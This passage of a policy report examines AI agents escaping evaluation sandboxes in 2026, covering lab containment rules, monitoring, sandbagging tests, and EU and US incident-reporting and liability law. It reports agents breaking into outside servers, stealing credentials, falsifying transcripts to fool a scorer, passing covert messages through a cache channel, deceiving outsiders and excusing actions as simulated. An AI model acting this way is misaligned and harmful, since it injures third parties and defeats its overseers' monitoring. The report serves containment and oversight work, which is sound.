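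The safeguards would probably do worse in use than these results suggest, because the companies tested them in hindsight, knowing which runs were harmful and roughly what had happened in them. The companies published no matching figures for how often the monitors would have interrupted harmless tests, which matters because a monitor that flagged every run would also have caught every incident. The tests also cover only cases that somebody eventually found, so they leave out any kind of harm that both the original monitoring and the later searches missed.

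A replay also uses a fixed record, so it cannot show how a real agent would have responded to being stopped. Anthropic's replays after a denial were too few to show how often the agent would have found another way. A replay also cannot measure what people would have done. OpenAI's June alert would have counted as a success in a detection test, yet the run continued.

### Who can stop a run, and how quickly

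OpenAI's new rules address that failure. The company wants to monitor the chain of thought in every run where a model has tools, and it aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment.

Once the responders have the alert, they have a separate limit of 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. This new rule reverses the default staff followed in June, when they let a test continue because nobody saw a need to stop it.

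An hour could still pass between the first sign of trouble and a pause. On 11 July, a Hugging Face server leaked its credentials three minutes after an agent uploaded the malicious dataset, and the credentials were on the message board 26 minutes after that. The new limits would probably not have prevented that leak, but they could have stopped what followed, because the agents took almost 13 more hours to get from their first command on a production server to administrator-level access across several clusters. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends a test automatically if the staff it pages do not respond soon enough.

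Responders also have to find everything that needs stopping. After the July alert, OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models, but it then found another version and shut that down on 29 July. It is developing tools to halt tests across the company by type of agent, type of work or task. It is also adding tripwires, decoys that a legitimate run has no reason to touch, so an alarm from one should be easier to interpret than a port sweep.

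Anthropic now uses a live classifier for escape attempts that blocks the action and ends the task before alerting a person. A false alarm loses one test run, which is a small loss compared with a break-in. Anthropic uses a modified version during training so that the model does not learn to avoid the monitor. It now asks its outside evaluators to use live monitoring too. UK AISI is introducing monitors that can block actions during a test. Hugging Face has changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

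Stopping the agent does not help a victim whose passwords it has already taken. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen credentials. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday and began notifying the organisations on Monday, but was still trying to reach one of them when it published its account three days later. It notified the Philadelphia police nine or ten days after finding the false tip. OpenAI's new protocol will specify who coordinates such notices, but the company has not announced a deadline for sending them.

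## What do laboratories and evaluators now require of a test environment?

Before the summer of 2026, much of the advice on testing frontier models was about getting accurate results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (29 May 2026) lists what a test report should disclose, such as the model's tools, computing budget and safeguards, but leaves out how the tester contained the model. Since August, several of the organisations involved in the incidents have written containment rules or promised to.

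### Anthropic's practices for partners

On 31 August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices that it says it also follows. It singled out cyber tests because they reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and testers run them many thousands of times. Anthropic also admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, which left few other safeguards when the configuration was wrong.

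By default, a cyber test should now run in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The only outside connection should be to the API, the interface through which software reaches the model on Anthropic's servers. This rule would prevent the kind of open connection present in Irregular's exercises. It would also exclude a shared package service like the one that OpenAI's agents took over, so testers have to install the software a task needs before it starts.

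The tester's API keys should stay outside the test environment. An agent that could read one might use it to start more copies of the model without the tester's limits. The most similar failure of the summer involved OpenAI's shared package credential, which let agents leave notes for one another.

Testers should verify this configuration before every evaluation. Irregular's exercises had an open connection for about six months before anyone noticed. To catch such a fault, a tester has to check the connections of every machine in the exercise, not just the agent's own.

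The model then tests its own sandbox, first by studying the configuration for weaknesses and then by trying to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the test closely, the model has no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. Anthropic would like partners to do this testing at length because an evaluation can involve thousands of runs. The practice responds to OpenAI's experience in July, when agents found weaknesses in the package service that the company's engineers had missed.

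Using the tested model as the attacker ensures that the attacker is as capable as the model the sandbox will hold. But a failed attempt is reassuring only if the model really tried. OpenAI's playbook warns of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this by suggesting to it that a high score might lead to retraining or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the control samples. A model asked to break out of its sandbox would also have good reason to suspect a test.

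Partners should also confirm that each task is solvable in principle. Several of the summer's agents went looking elsewhere after their targets disappeared or their tasks proved impossible. OpenAI's playbook had already recommended checking for unsolvable tasks because they make a model seem less capable than it is. The same check therefore improves both accuracy and containment. The check has to cover the whole run because a target can shut down partway through. Even a solvable task may be too hard for the model under test, which is unavoidable if the tester wants to find the limit of the model's ability.

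Every prompt should state the scope, including the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries. Anthropic wants testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open, the instruction still applies but the claim becomes false. A model that believes the false claim may then conclude that the real websites it can see are part of the simulation, and one that doesn't believe it still hasn't been told to stay away. Listing permitted actions also fills a gap in UK AISI's prompt, which named the networks to attack but did not prohibit deceiving people.

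Finally, a monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout the run. If the model leaves its scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. Anthropic had mostly relied on reviewing runs afterwards, which live monitoring replaces. The monitor must also be given the scope of the exercise, so that it can ignore attacks on the target machines and flag attacks on any others. This addresses Irregular's complaint that existing tools flag legitimate hacking. The new monitor may still be unreliable, since Anthropic's older offline monitor accepted Mythos 5's excuse that everything was simulated.

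### Changes at the British institute

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in August and promised to make three changes before restarting them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during each run, and a reassessment of how it designs tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 1 October 2026) reports that the institute had made all three with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute could then resume most of its evaluations, but described this as the first phase of the work.

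The institute no longer provides internet access in cyber ranges by default and now requires a specific justification for it. It also planned to check that the agent can solve each task by the intended route. This wording is stricter than Anthropic's and corresponds to the institute's own mistake, the faulty prompt in some of its July runs.

UK AISI's other new principle is that testers should assume a capable model may exceed its assigned scope, and should limit in advance what it could do in that case. Anthropic's rule on scope depends partly on the model obeying an instruction. A tester would want both, because UK AISI's principle covers the case in which the model does not obey.

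The pause lasted about two months. Anthropic restarted its outside cyber tests in under six weeks. Such delays are part of the harm from a containment failure, because developers kept producing new models while the institute's riskiest tests were on hold.

### OpenAI, Irregular and the rest of the industry

On 4 August, OpenAI announced a review of how it works with outside testers. The review would cover how to identify higher-risk tests, agree on their scope, and decide on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. OpenAI also intended to set expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring and when to stop a test, and to clarify who must be notified of an incident. These subjects match the failures well, but the announcement gave testers no specific requirements to follow.

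OpenAI's November account of its safeguards across a model's life includes an automatic stop. 日本時事新聞 reports that training work ends if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Reaching the internet is itself the violation, so nobody has to judge whether the model's behaviour was dangerous. Staff still decide on other alerts. On 9 November, OpenAI also introduced Control Room, which it describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

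OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes requiring developers to document their safeguards in a structured way before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company was still working on a framework for this.

Irregular disabled the exercise that used the real company's name, expanded its manual review of what models do, and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to document each exercise's set-up and assumptions with the customer, which should prevent another misunderstanding about whether a model is online. Irregular wants testers to recheck fictional names before each run, and proposes that companies agree in advance on how to share transcripts after an incident, so that negotiations don't delay the investigation.

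Irregular has promised an open white paper on running cyber evaluations safely, with particular attention to internet access, and OpenAI said it would take part. A common document could help because several laboratories used the same exercises in the summer but understood them differently.

Google has mentioned changes to its tests. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, as do Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, so the Forum would be a natural place to agree on common rules. The Forum published briefs on incident reporting in May and on security practices for AI agents in June, but in September its publications list had no title on containing evaluations.

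Governments' testing bodies have a ten-member network that includes the British and American institutes. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first guidance document on 23 July. Anthropic disclosed its break-ins a week later, so the guidance could not draw on them.

In the table, "binding" means a commitment that one organisation makes to another, "voluntary" means a rule that an organisation sets for itself and can change, and "announced" means a plan or a review.

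| Organisation | Requirement | Applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No internet by default; keys outside; checks before each evaluation; solvable tasks; written scope; live monitoring | Partners testing unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards | Binding once a partner commits |
| Anthropic | The same practices | Its own cyber evaluations | Voluntary |
| Anthropic | Companion practices | Partners with access to Mythos 5 | Announced |
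| UK AISI | Justified internet access; live monitoring; redesigned tests | Its own evaluations | Voluntary |
| OpenAI | Offline training; automatic stop if a model reaches the internet | Its own frontier research | Voluntary |
| OpenAI | Expectations on scope, isolation, credentials, monitoring and notification | Outside testers of its models | Announced |
| OpenAI | Structured safety documentation | Frontier training runs | Announced |
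| Irregular | More manual review; a team to challenge assumptions | Its own exercises | Voluntary |
| Irregular | Set-ups documented with customers; names rechecked before each run | Its own exercises | Announced |
| Frontier Model Forum | Guidance on agent security and incident reporting | AI developers | Voluntary |

Even the binding entry is fairly soft. Anthropic writes "should" throughout, says partners should "ideally" test the sandbox at length, and names no penalty if they don't. It can enforce its requirements mainly by refusing to supply the model.

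### What an offline test can miss

Real attackers can use the internet to look up a recently discovered flaw, download a tool that exploits it and study the target's public website. UK AISI gave its agents open internet access for this reason. Irregular still considers controlled internet access critical for some tests, and argues that less realistic scenarios are less useful for finding dangers before a model's release.

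Suppose a developer tests whether its model can break into a simulated firm whose outdated mail server has a flaw that researchers published after the model's training ended. Tested offline, the model has no information about the flaw and fails, so the developer releases it with light safeguards. A criminal then gives the model a web browser, and it finds the flaw in minutes. The criminal's victims are also third parties, and they could far outnumber the people a badly contained test would affect.

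OpenAI's playbook argues that a test of a model's maximum ability must give it the tools and budget that a capable user would. If a weak set-up keeps the model from doing something it otherwise could, the score does not measure what the tester claims. In a UK AISI cyber range, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. The gain came from budget, not internet access, but it shows how much a restricted test can understate a model's ability.

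Open access can inflate the score, so an unrestricted test is not necessarily more accurate. A model with a browser may find the answers, as Kimi K3 did, and appear more capable than it is. Other forms of cheating have a similar effect. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the first results suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after METR discounted the successes that came from reward hacking.

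A developer can also allow for the weakness of an offline test by reporting its result as a lower bound, as the playbook recommends when a model was still improving at the end of a test. The developer could then choose stronger safeguards than the score alone seemed to require, though how much stronger is partly guesswork unless someone has run comparable tasks with and without internet access. Still, it is easier to add safeguards after an underestimate than to undo an intrusion into someone else's system.

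The trade-off extends beyond internet access to the design of the harness. To bring out a model's full ability, the playbook favours harnesses that preserve the model's progress over long runs and retry failed actions. Several of the summer's incidents happened late in long runs, after a persistent model had tried all the permitted routes. Testers who follow the advice from May therefore have a greater need for the containment rules from August than those who run short, simple tests.

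### Options between open and offline

If agents need the internet only to download tools, a tester can install a large collection of hacking tools in the sandbox beforehand. This is easy and opens no internet connection, but the agent cannot download any tool the tester left out.

A recorded copy of part of the web lets an agent do some of the research an attacker would do, since it can search and read but cannot act on real sites. The tester can also remove the answers to the test and add descriptions of recent flaws. A recording works well for the mail server case, but it is much less useful for testing whether a model can deceive people online, because recorded pages do not reply. Simulated people can reply, but a capable model may notice that they are artificial. OpenAI has gone furthest in replacing the live web, with the offline web environment it built for training.

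With filtered access, the agent uses the live internet but is limited to certain sites or kinds of request. UK AISI is now adding such controls to its cyber ranges. The information stays current, and the tester does not have to maintain a copy of it. But a useful site may also let an agent do harm, as GitHub did in UK AISI's tests.

Anthropic allows live access in exceptional cases. For unreleased models, it and the evaluator decide together whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. Containment then depends mostly on the monitor, which may have to catch the first out-of-scope request, since a single request can be enough to exploit a flaw in someone's server.

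A tester could reduce that burden by doing thousands of runs offline and only a few online, with a person watching each online run. Comparing the two sets of results would also help show how much the offline runs understate the model's ability. But limiting the number of online runs would not be enough to make them safe. In UK AISI's July tests, agents exceeded their scope in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, a tester should expect it to happen in one or two of 20 online runs, or in about four at Mythos 5's rate of nine runs in 43.

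Anthropic and UK AISI now keep test environments offline by default and allow justified exceptions, which seems reasonable for most tests. Much of what an attacker gets from the internet is information, which a tester can copy into the sandbox. Live access is most justified for testing how a model behaves towards real services and people, but a failure in those tests is also the most likely to hurt someone.

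### Who is exempt and who checks

Anthropic's practices do not apply to customers who use models with safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5. This exemption is sensible for a rule about hacking tests, since few customers could work with an agent that has no internet access. But cyber safeguards do not prevent every kind of harm to outsiders. The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from a model already on the market, in a test unrelated to hacking, so a rule limited to cyber evaluations would not have covered it. Anthropic later decided to take all its internal evaluations offline, but that decision did not extend to partners' tests.

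Partners with access to Mythos 5 are a more worrying exception. They use it without cyber safeguards, as evaluators do, and may be doing defensive security work that involves real systems. When Anthropic published its practices for evaluators in August, it was still developing the companion rules for these partners.

Compliance depends mainly on the organisations themselves. Anthropic names no outside body to inspect its partners' test environments or its own. Anthropic and UK AISI each planned a review with METR, but those reviews concern past incidents, not ongoing compliance. A laboratory can check some of the rules itself because an outside tester's prompts pass through its API. It could confirm that a prompt states the scope, or notice that a model was discussing a real company. It could not see whether the tester had left another connection open, which was the fault in Irregular's exercises.

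Government institutes have little power to fill this gap. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that UK AISI cannot legally compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill. It may therefore hesitate to criticise a laboratory's containment harshly. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explains that the institute wants to help develop practices that could later inform formal standards, without mandating requirements for developers.

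Laboratories control access to unreleased models, which gives them more leverage over testers than testers have over them. That leverage disappears once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then remove the model's safeguards and run it in a hacking exercise without having to tell a laboratory whether the sandbox is connected to the internet.

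## What do law and official standards require, and who answers for the damage?

Frontier developers can change their own containment rules at will, but they are now also bound by statutes, which mostly concern disasters. These statutes require the largest companies to assess extreme risks, publish plans for managing them and report the worst incidents to officials. A break-in at a single company, the typical harm of 2026, often falls below the statutes' thresholds, and their reporting rules do not require a developer to tell the organisation its model broke into.

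### Europe's five-day rule

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. These developers must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model and its infrastructure from attack, and report serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2025 as the start of these duties and 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Most of the break-ins happened before the enforcement date.

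The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers a detailed way to comply with the Act. Following it is voluntary and is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The experts who led the drafting of its safety and security chapter assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would face these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

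It is not entirely clear whether the Act covers internal tests. Under Recital 115, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers should report serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use". But Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and recitals do not override articles. OpenAI could argue that the Act did not cover the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, because the company never intended to release it. That argument would be harder for GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that took part in the same attack.

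The Code more clearly covers development before release, and its definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards, like those in many of the summer's tests. The law firm act legal confirms in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the incident duties a developer accepts under the Code apply throughout a model's life.

The Code addresses containment through risk assessment. A developer decides how much systemic risk is acceptable, checks whether its model exceeds that level and, if so, adds safety or security measures and checks again. A systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A developer could therefore conclude that a faulty sandbox exposing one small company posed no systemic risk. The Code also treats AI models as possible insider threats, but it defines insider threats as threats to an organisation's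 own sensitive resources, such as model weights.

The reporting rules fit the incidents of 2026 better. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, after learning that its model was involved. The limit is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health or property. A developer must report even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was responsible. OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials among its agents' files on 20 July, so a five-day limit would have expired on 25 July at the latest. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and would have had until 29 July. Either company might have disputed whether a particular breach was "serious".

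After the first report, the developer must update the authorities at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. An incident counts as resolved only once the developer has taken steps to repair the harm, if possible, and to address the systemic risk behind it. This is the closest any of these texts comes to requiring developers to help victims.

Developers following the Code must also reassess their safety framework if a near miss suggests that a model's systemic risk is unacceptable. The takeover of OpenAI's package service in June was arguably such a warning. A formal reassessment might not have stopped the tests, but it would have involved more people in the decision than the on-call staff who let them continue.

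### The high bar in California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state, normally every three months.

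SB 53 therefore applies inside the laboratory, but only to catastrophic risks. It defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a single incident will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. The attack on Hugging Face involved similar conduct but caused far less damage.

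A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count. The exception might cover the OpenAI agents that falsified transcripts to fool a scorer, because ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not deception. But OpenAI would be the first to judge whether the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

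Anthropic's four break-ins fit the definition even less well, because the company found no attempt to evade its oversight. The agent in UK AISI's tests did deceive people, but they were outsiders. So a model could break into a stranger's systems, take personal data and delete an account without California requiring anyone to report it.

SB 53 can make a voluntary containment rule enforceable, although it does not specify how to build a sandbox. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For example, if a developer commits in its framework to keeping dangerous tests offline and then breaks that commitment, the state's Attorney General can sue. This gives developers a reason to promise less. The penalty is also small for companies of this size. For one just above the $500 million revenue threshold, it is at most 0.2% of annual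 revenue per violation.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. The Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that it has occurred or have enough facts to reasonably believe so. This makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an investigation. Both states require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

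New York could go further under the State Senate's *S. 10456* (2026), a bill introduced in May that would require minimum standards for developers' frameworks, with regulations due by July 2028. Regulators could use these standards to require particular forms of containment instead of leaving the choice to each company.

### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 concerns models nearly ready for release. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough to be covered, and developers can then submit them for government review. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises companies to consider allowing up to 30 days for the review. Because the review comes shortly before release,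 it would miss much of the training and testing during which the summer's break-ins occurred.

The order creates no licensing system, but Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the order's review periods and other arrangements. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House and the leading companies agreed on a voluntary framework in August, but that the government kept the text private. While it stays private, the framework is of little use to outside evaluators or to anyone trying to judge whether a laboratory met it.

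NIST, the national standards agency, which houses CAISI, is the natural source of a public federal standard. Its AI guidance is voluntary, but state law gives it some indirect force, because California and New York require developers' frameworks to explain how they incorporate national standards. A NIST standard for containing agents would therefore matter even without a federal statute. But the June order gives CAISI no role, and the Commerce Department would not tell Axios' *AI+ Government* why.

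The federal text that comes closest to addressing containment is a promise that leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September, the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.

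Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) describes it similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration agreed on several. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce how they will put controls in place. These include controls "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold the first board reviews by then.

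The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are standards to audit against. No date has been set for the audits to finish, according to *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026). The accord also doesn't bind the outside evaluators, although a fault in one evaluator's exercises led to break-ins by several signatories' models. The accord could gain some legal force if companies wrote its controls into their published frameworks, because California could then penalise them for not following those frameworks.

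### Should government testing be compulsory?

Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, wants binding rules. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) cites the loss-of-control incidents of the previous six months and calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also proposes that every agent have its own identity, an accountable owner and only the permissions its task requires. Controls outside the model would enforce those limits and keep records that others can verify. The most consequential systems would have a "safety brake" under external control that could pause, isolate or shut down an agent.

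The proposals for agents address the failures of 2026 more directly than the testing requirement does. For example, giving each agent a separate identity and narrow permissions would have ruled out OpenAI's shared package credential. Mandatory testing before release would come too late for a model that breaks out during training. It would also require governments to run more dangerous tests, and UK AISI's experience shows that a government tester can fail to contain them. Microsoft calls for investment in secure testing infrastructure, which would have to come before the testing.

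Microsoft also distinguishes between critical incidents, which companies would have to report, and near misses, which they could share with legal protection. This division is sensible because a company that fears punishment for every near miss may avoid looking for them, and Anthropic found its first three break-ins only by searching old transcripts.

Critics of mandatory rules worry about competition and government power. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump cancelled a signing event for an earlier version of the June order because he did not want to "get in the way of" the American lead over China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft would have made the review mandatory. Juan Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, objects even to the voluntary version's influence over who gets early access to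 models, and warns that officials could use it as a weapon.

Another objection is that state rules are inconsistent. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, points out that the different reporting deadlines conflict with the administration's push for a single federal approach. A company could meet both deadlines by following the shorter one, so this difference is not a great burden. Conflicting technical rules for sandboxes would be more serious.

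The argument about competition has some force against long delays before release, but much less against a rule that keeps hacking tests away from strangers' computers, because Anthropic and UK AISI adopted such rules within weeks of their incidents and continued testing.

The table gives the status of each text in early December 2026.

| Text | Status | Does it cover internal testing? | What it requires for containment | Deadline for reporting incidents |
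|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law; these duties began on 2 August 2025 | Disputable before a model reaches the market | Reduce systemic risk; protect the model and its infrastructure | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice | Official guidance, July 2025; voluntary | Yes | Measures that make systemic risk acceptable | 5 days for a serious cyberattack; 2–15 days for other harm |
| California's SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | Yes, for catastrophic risk | Whatever the developer's framework promises | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk |
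| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yes, for catastrophic risk | Whatever the developer's framework promises | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Executive order on frontier models | Issued 2 June 2026; voluntary for developers | No, it covers review before release | None | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary promise, 29 September 2026; deadlines added 3 December | Yes | Controls on unexpected access; minimum standards due 31 January 2027 | None |
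| New York's S. 10456 | Bill introduced 15 May 2026 | Depends on later regulations | Minimum standards for frameworks | None |
| Microsoft's framework | Proposal, December 2026 | Mainly through its rules for agents | Limited permissions, outside controls and a safety brake | Mandatory for critical incidents; no period given |

### Who tells the victim?

Under these laws, developers report incidents to officials. California and New York exempt the reports from public-records laws, so a victim could not obtain one through a records request. The states will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in January 2027 in California and a year later in New York. Members of the public can also file reports, but an affected organisation can do so only if it knows that something happened and that an AI model was involved.

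Victims in 2026 therefore learned of incidents only through their own monitoring or if the operator chose to tell them. Hugging Face detected its own intrusion, but the Philadelphia police heard about the false tip only after 81 days. Officials could learn much sooner, as when UK AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities on the day it detected its agents' activity, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*.

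Delay matters because a victim cannot replace a stolen password it does not know about. The victim may also have legal duties. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that learns of a breach of personal data generally has 72 hours to tell its regulator, and must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A company may therefore have to explain to its customers a breach that began in a laboratory's test, when only the laboratory has the evidence.

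Any of these laws could, with a small change, require developers to notify the affected organisation as well as the state. This would probably help victims more than a shorter deadline for reporting to officials. Some delay would still be unavoidable, because investigators may need time to work out who owns the affected system.

### Laws written for human hackers

Accessing someone's computer without permission is a crime in most countries, but the offence usually depends on the person's intent. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires intent to gain access and knowledge that the access is unauthorised.

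A model isn't a legal person, so prosecutors would have to find this intent in someone at the laboratory or the evaluator. That is easy when a user orders an agent to attack a company, because the agent is then the user's tool. It is much harder in the incidents in this report, where no one is known to have wanted the models to enter real systems. OpenAI's staff knew in June that agents had broken out of their intended limits, and a prosecutor might call the decision to continue reckless. But recklessness is not intent to break in, and the American statute punishes reckless damage only when it follows intentional access.

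Ropes & Gray notes that the June order calls on the Justice Department to enforce existing criminal laws against AI-enabled cyberattacks, including attacks by autonomous agents. An executive order can set priorities for prosecutors, but it cannot remove an intent requirement from a criminal law.

California and New York define catastrophic risk in a way that doesn't require proof of what the model or its developer intended. The definition covers unsupervised conduct by a model that would be a crime such as theft or extortion "if the conduct had been committed by a human", and it lists cyberattacks separately. A similar test could work for smaller intrusions, though it would suit a civil penalty better than a prison sentence, since it would punish people for an outcome they may not have wanted.

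The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also allows some victims to sue for their losses. They must prove a violation, including intent, and they cannot sue under the Act for the negligent design of software, so most victims of an accidental intrusion would need a different kind of claim.

### Negligence, contracts and insurance

Suppose a model under test enters a clinic's booking system through an internet connection that an evaluator left open. Nobody is injured, but the clinic closes for two days and pays a security firm to investigate. To win a negligence claim, the clinic would generally have to show that the laboratory or evaluator owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates.

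It has become easier to prove that a laboratory failed to take care. Before the summer of 2026, a laboratory could have said that few people expected a model to attack third parties during a test. Several companies have since published accounts of what went wrong, and Anthropic has listed precautions it expects its partners to take. A court could treat those precautions as evidence of what a careful tester does, even though they are not law. Publishing good rules and then ignoring them might leave a laboratory in a worse position than having published none.

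The clinic's bigger problem may be that courts in many countries restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, meaning those that do not result from injury or property damage. Lost appointments and investigators' fees may fall into this category. Deleted or altered records might count as damaged property, but courts differ on how to treat data.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do little to help the clinic. Only the state can seek penalties under either law, and New York's law expressly gives private parties no right to sue over violations. Both laws leave existing remedies intact, so they do not block a negligence claim. New York's law also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

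That argument is likely whenever a laboratory and an evaluator share a boundary. The evaluator left the connection open. The laboratory switched off the classifiers and may have failed to check the environment or watch the run. A court could find both at fault and divide the damages. A contract between them can settle who ultimately pays, but it can't take away the rights of a clinic that never signed it. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular shows why such a contract should state which systems are connected and who checks them.

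For released products, the user is a third possible defendant. A user who tells an agent to break into the clinic is clearly responsible. Responsibility is less clear if the user asks for a list of appointment prices and the agent hits an obstacle, then uses an access token it finds in the clinic's website. The user chose the task and benefited from the result, but the developer knows more about the agent's tendencies. Since October 2026, Anthropic has publicly acknowledged that Claude sometimes works around restrictions in this way. Liability should arguably depend on control, so that the user answers for the task and the access they grant, and the developer answers for dangerous behaviour that an ordinary user could not foresee.

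Contract law is of little help to the clinic, which normally has no agreement with the laboratory. Hugging Face may have been in a better position because OpenAI was its customer, but its terms may not have covered the actions of escaped agents.

A new EU product liability directive may help some individuals. It treats software as a product and does not require proof of negligence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies only to products that reach the market after that date. Only natural persons can claim. They can claim for destroyed or corrupted data, but not for data used for professional purposes. A patient might therefore have a claim against the maker of a released agent, but the clinic would not. The directive would not cover an internal test model that never reached the market.

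Insurance could compensate the clinic sooner than a lawsuit would. Cyber policies commonly cover the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring systems, and the usual test is whether the access was unauthorised. But some policies may be written on the assumption that the attacker is human, or may exclude harm involving AI. A small organisation may also have no cyber policy, or its loss may be smaller than the deductible.

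A laboratory or evaluator needs a different kind of insurance, which covers claims by other people. Its insurer may refuse to pay for deliberate acts or for a known danger that the company did not disclose, so an earlier warning like OpenAI's in June matters. Insurers can also require precautions such as offline testing as a condition of cover. An insurer that pays the clinic can usually pursue whoever caused the loss, so a laboratory could face a claim from a large insurance company even if its victim could not have afforded to sue.

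## What would it take to guarantee that harm stays inside?

An insurer that covers a dangerous test will want to know how likely the test is to hurt someone outside it. The laboratory can answer with an absolute guarantee that a certain event can't happen, or with a bounded claim that it happens less often than a stated rate in a stated setting. Absolute guarantees are possible only for small parts of a test.

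### Where an absolute guarantee is possible

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a small program meets its specification. For a network filter, such a proof could cover every possible request, including those nobody thought to test. But the proof applies only to what the specification describes. A proof about the filter's code doesn't cover the processor underneath, so it would not have ruled out the cache channel that OpenAI's red-team agents used to exchange messages. It also doesn't cover a second cable that bypasses the filter.

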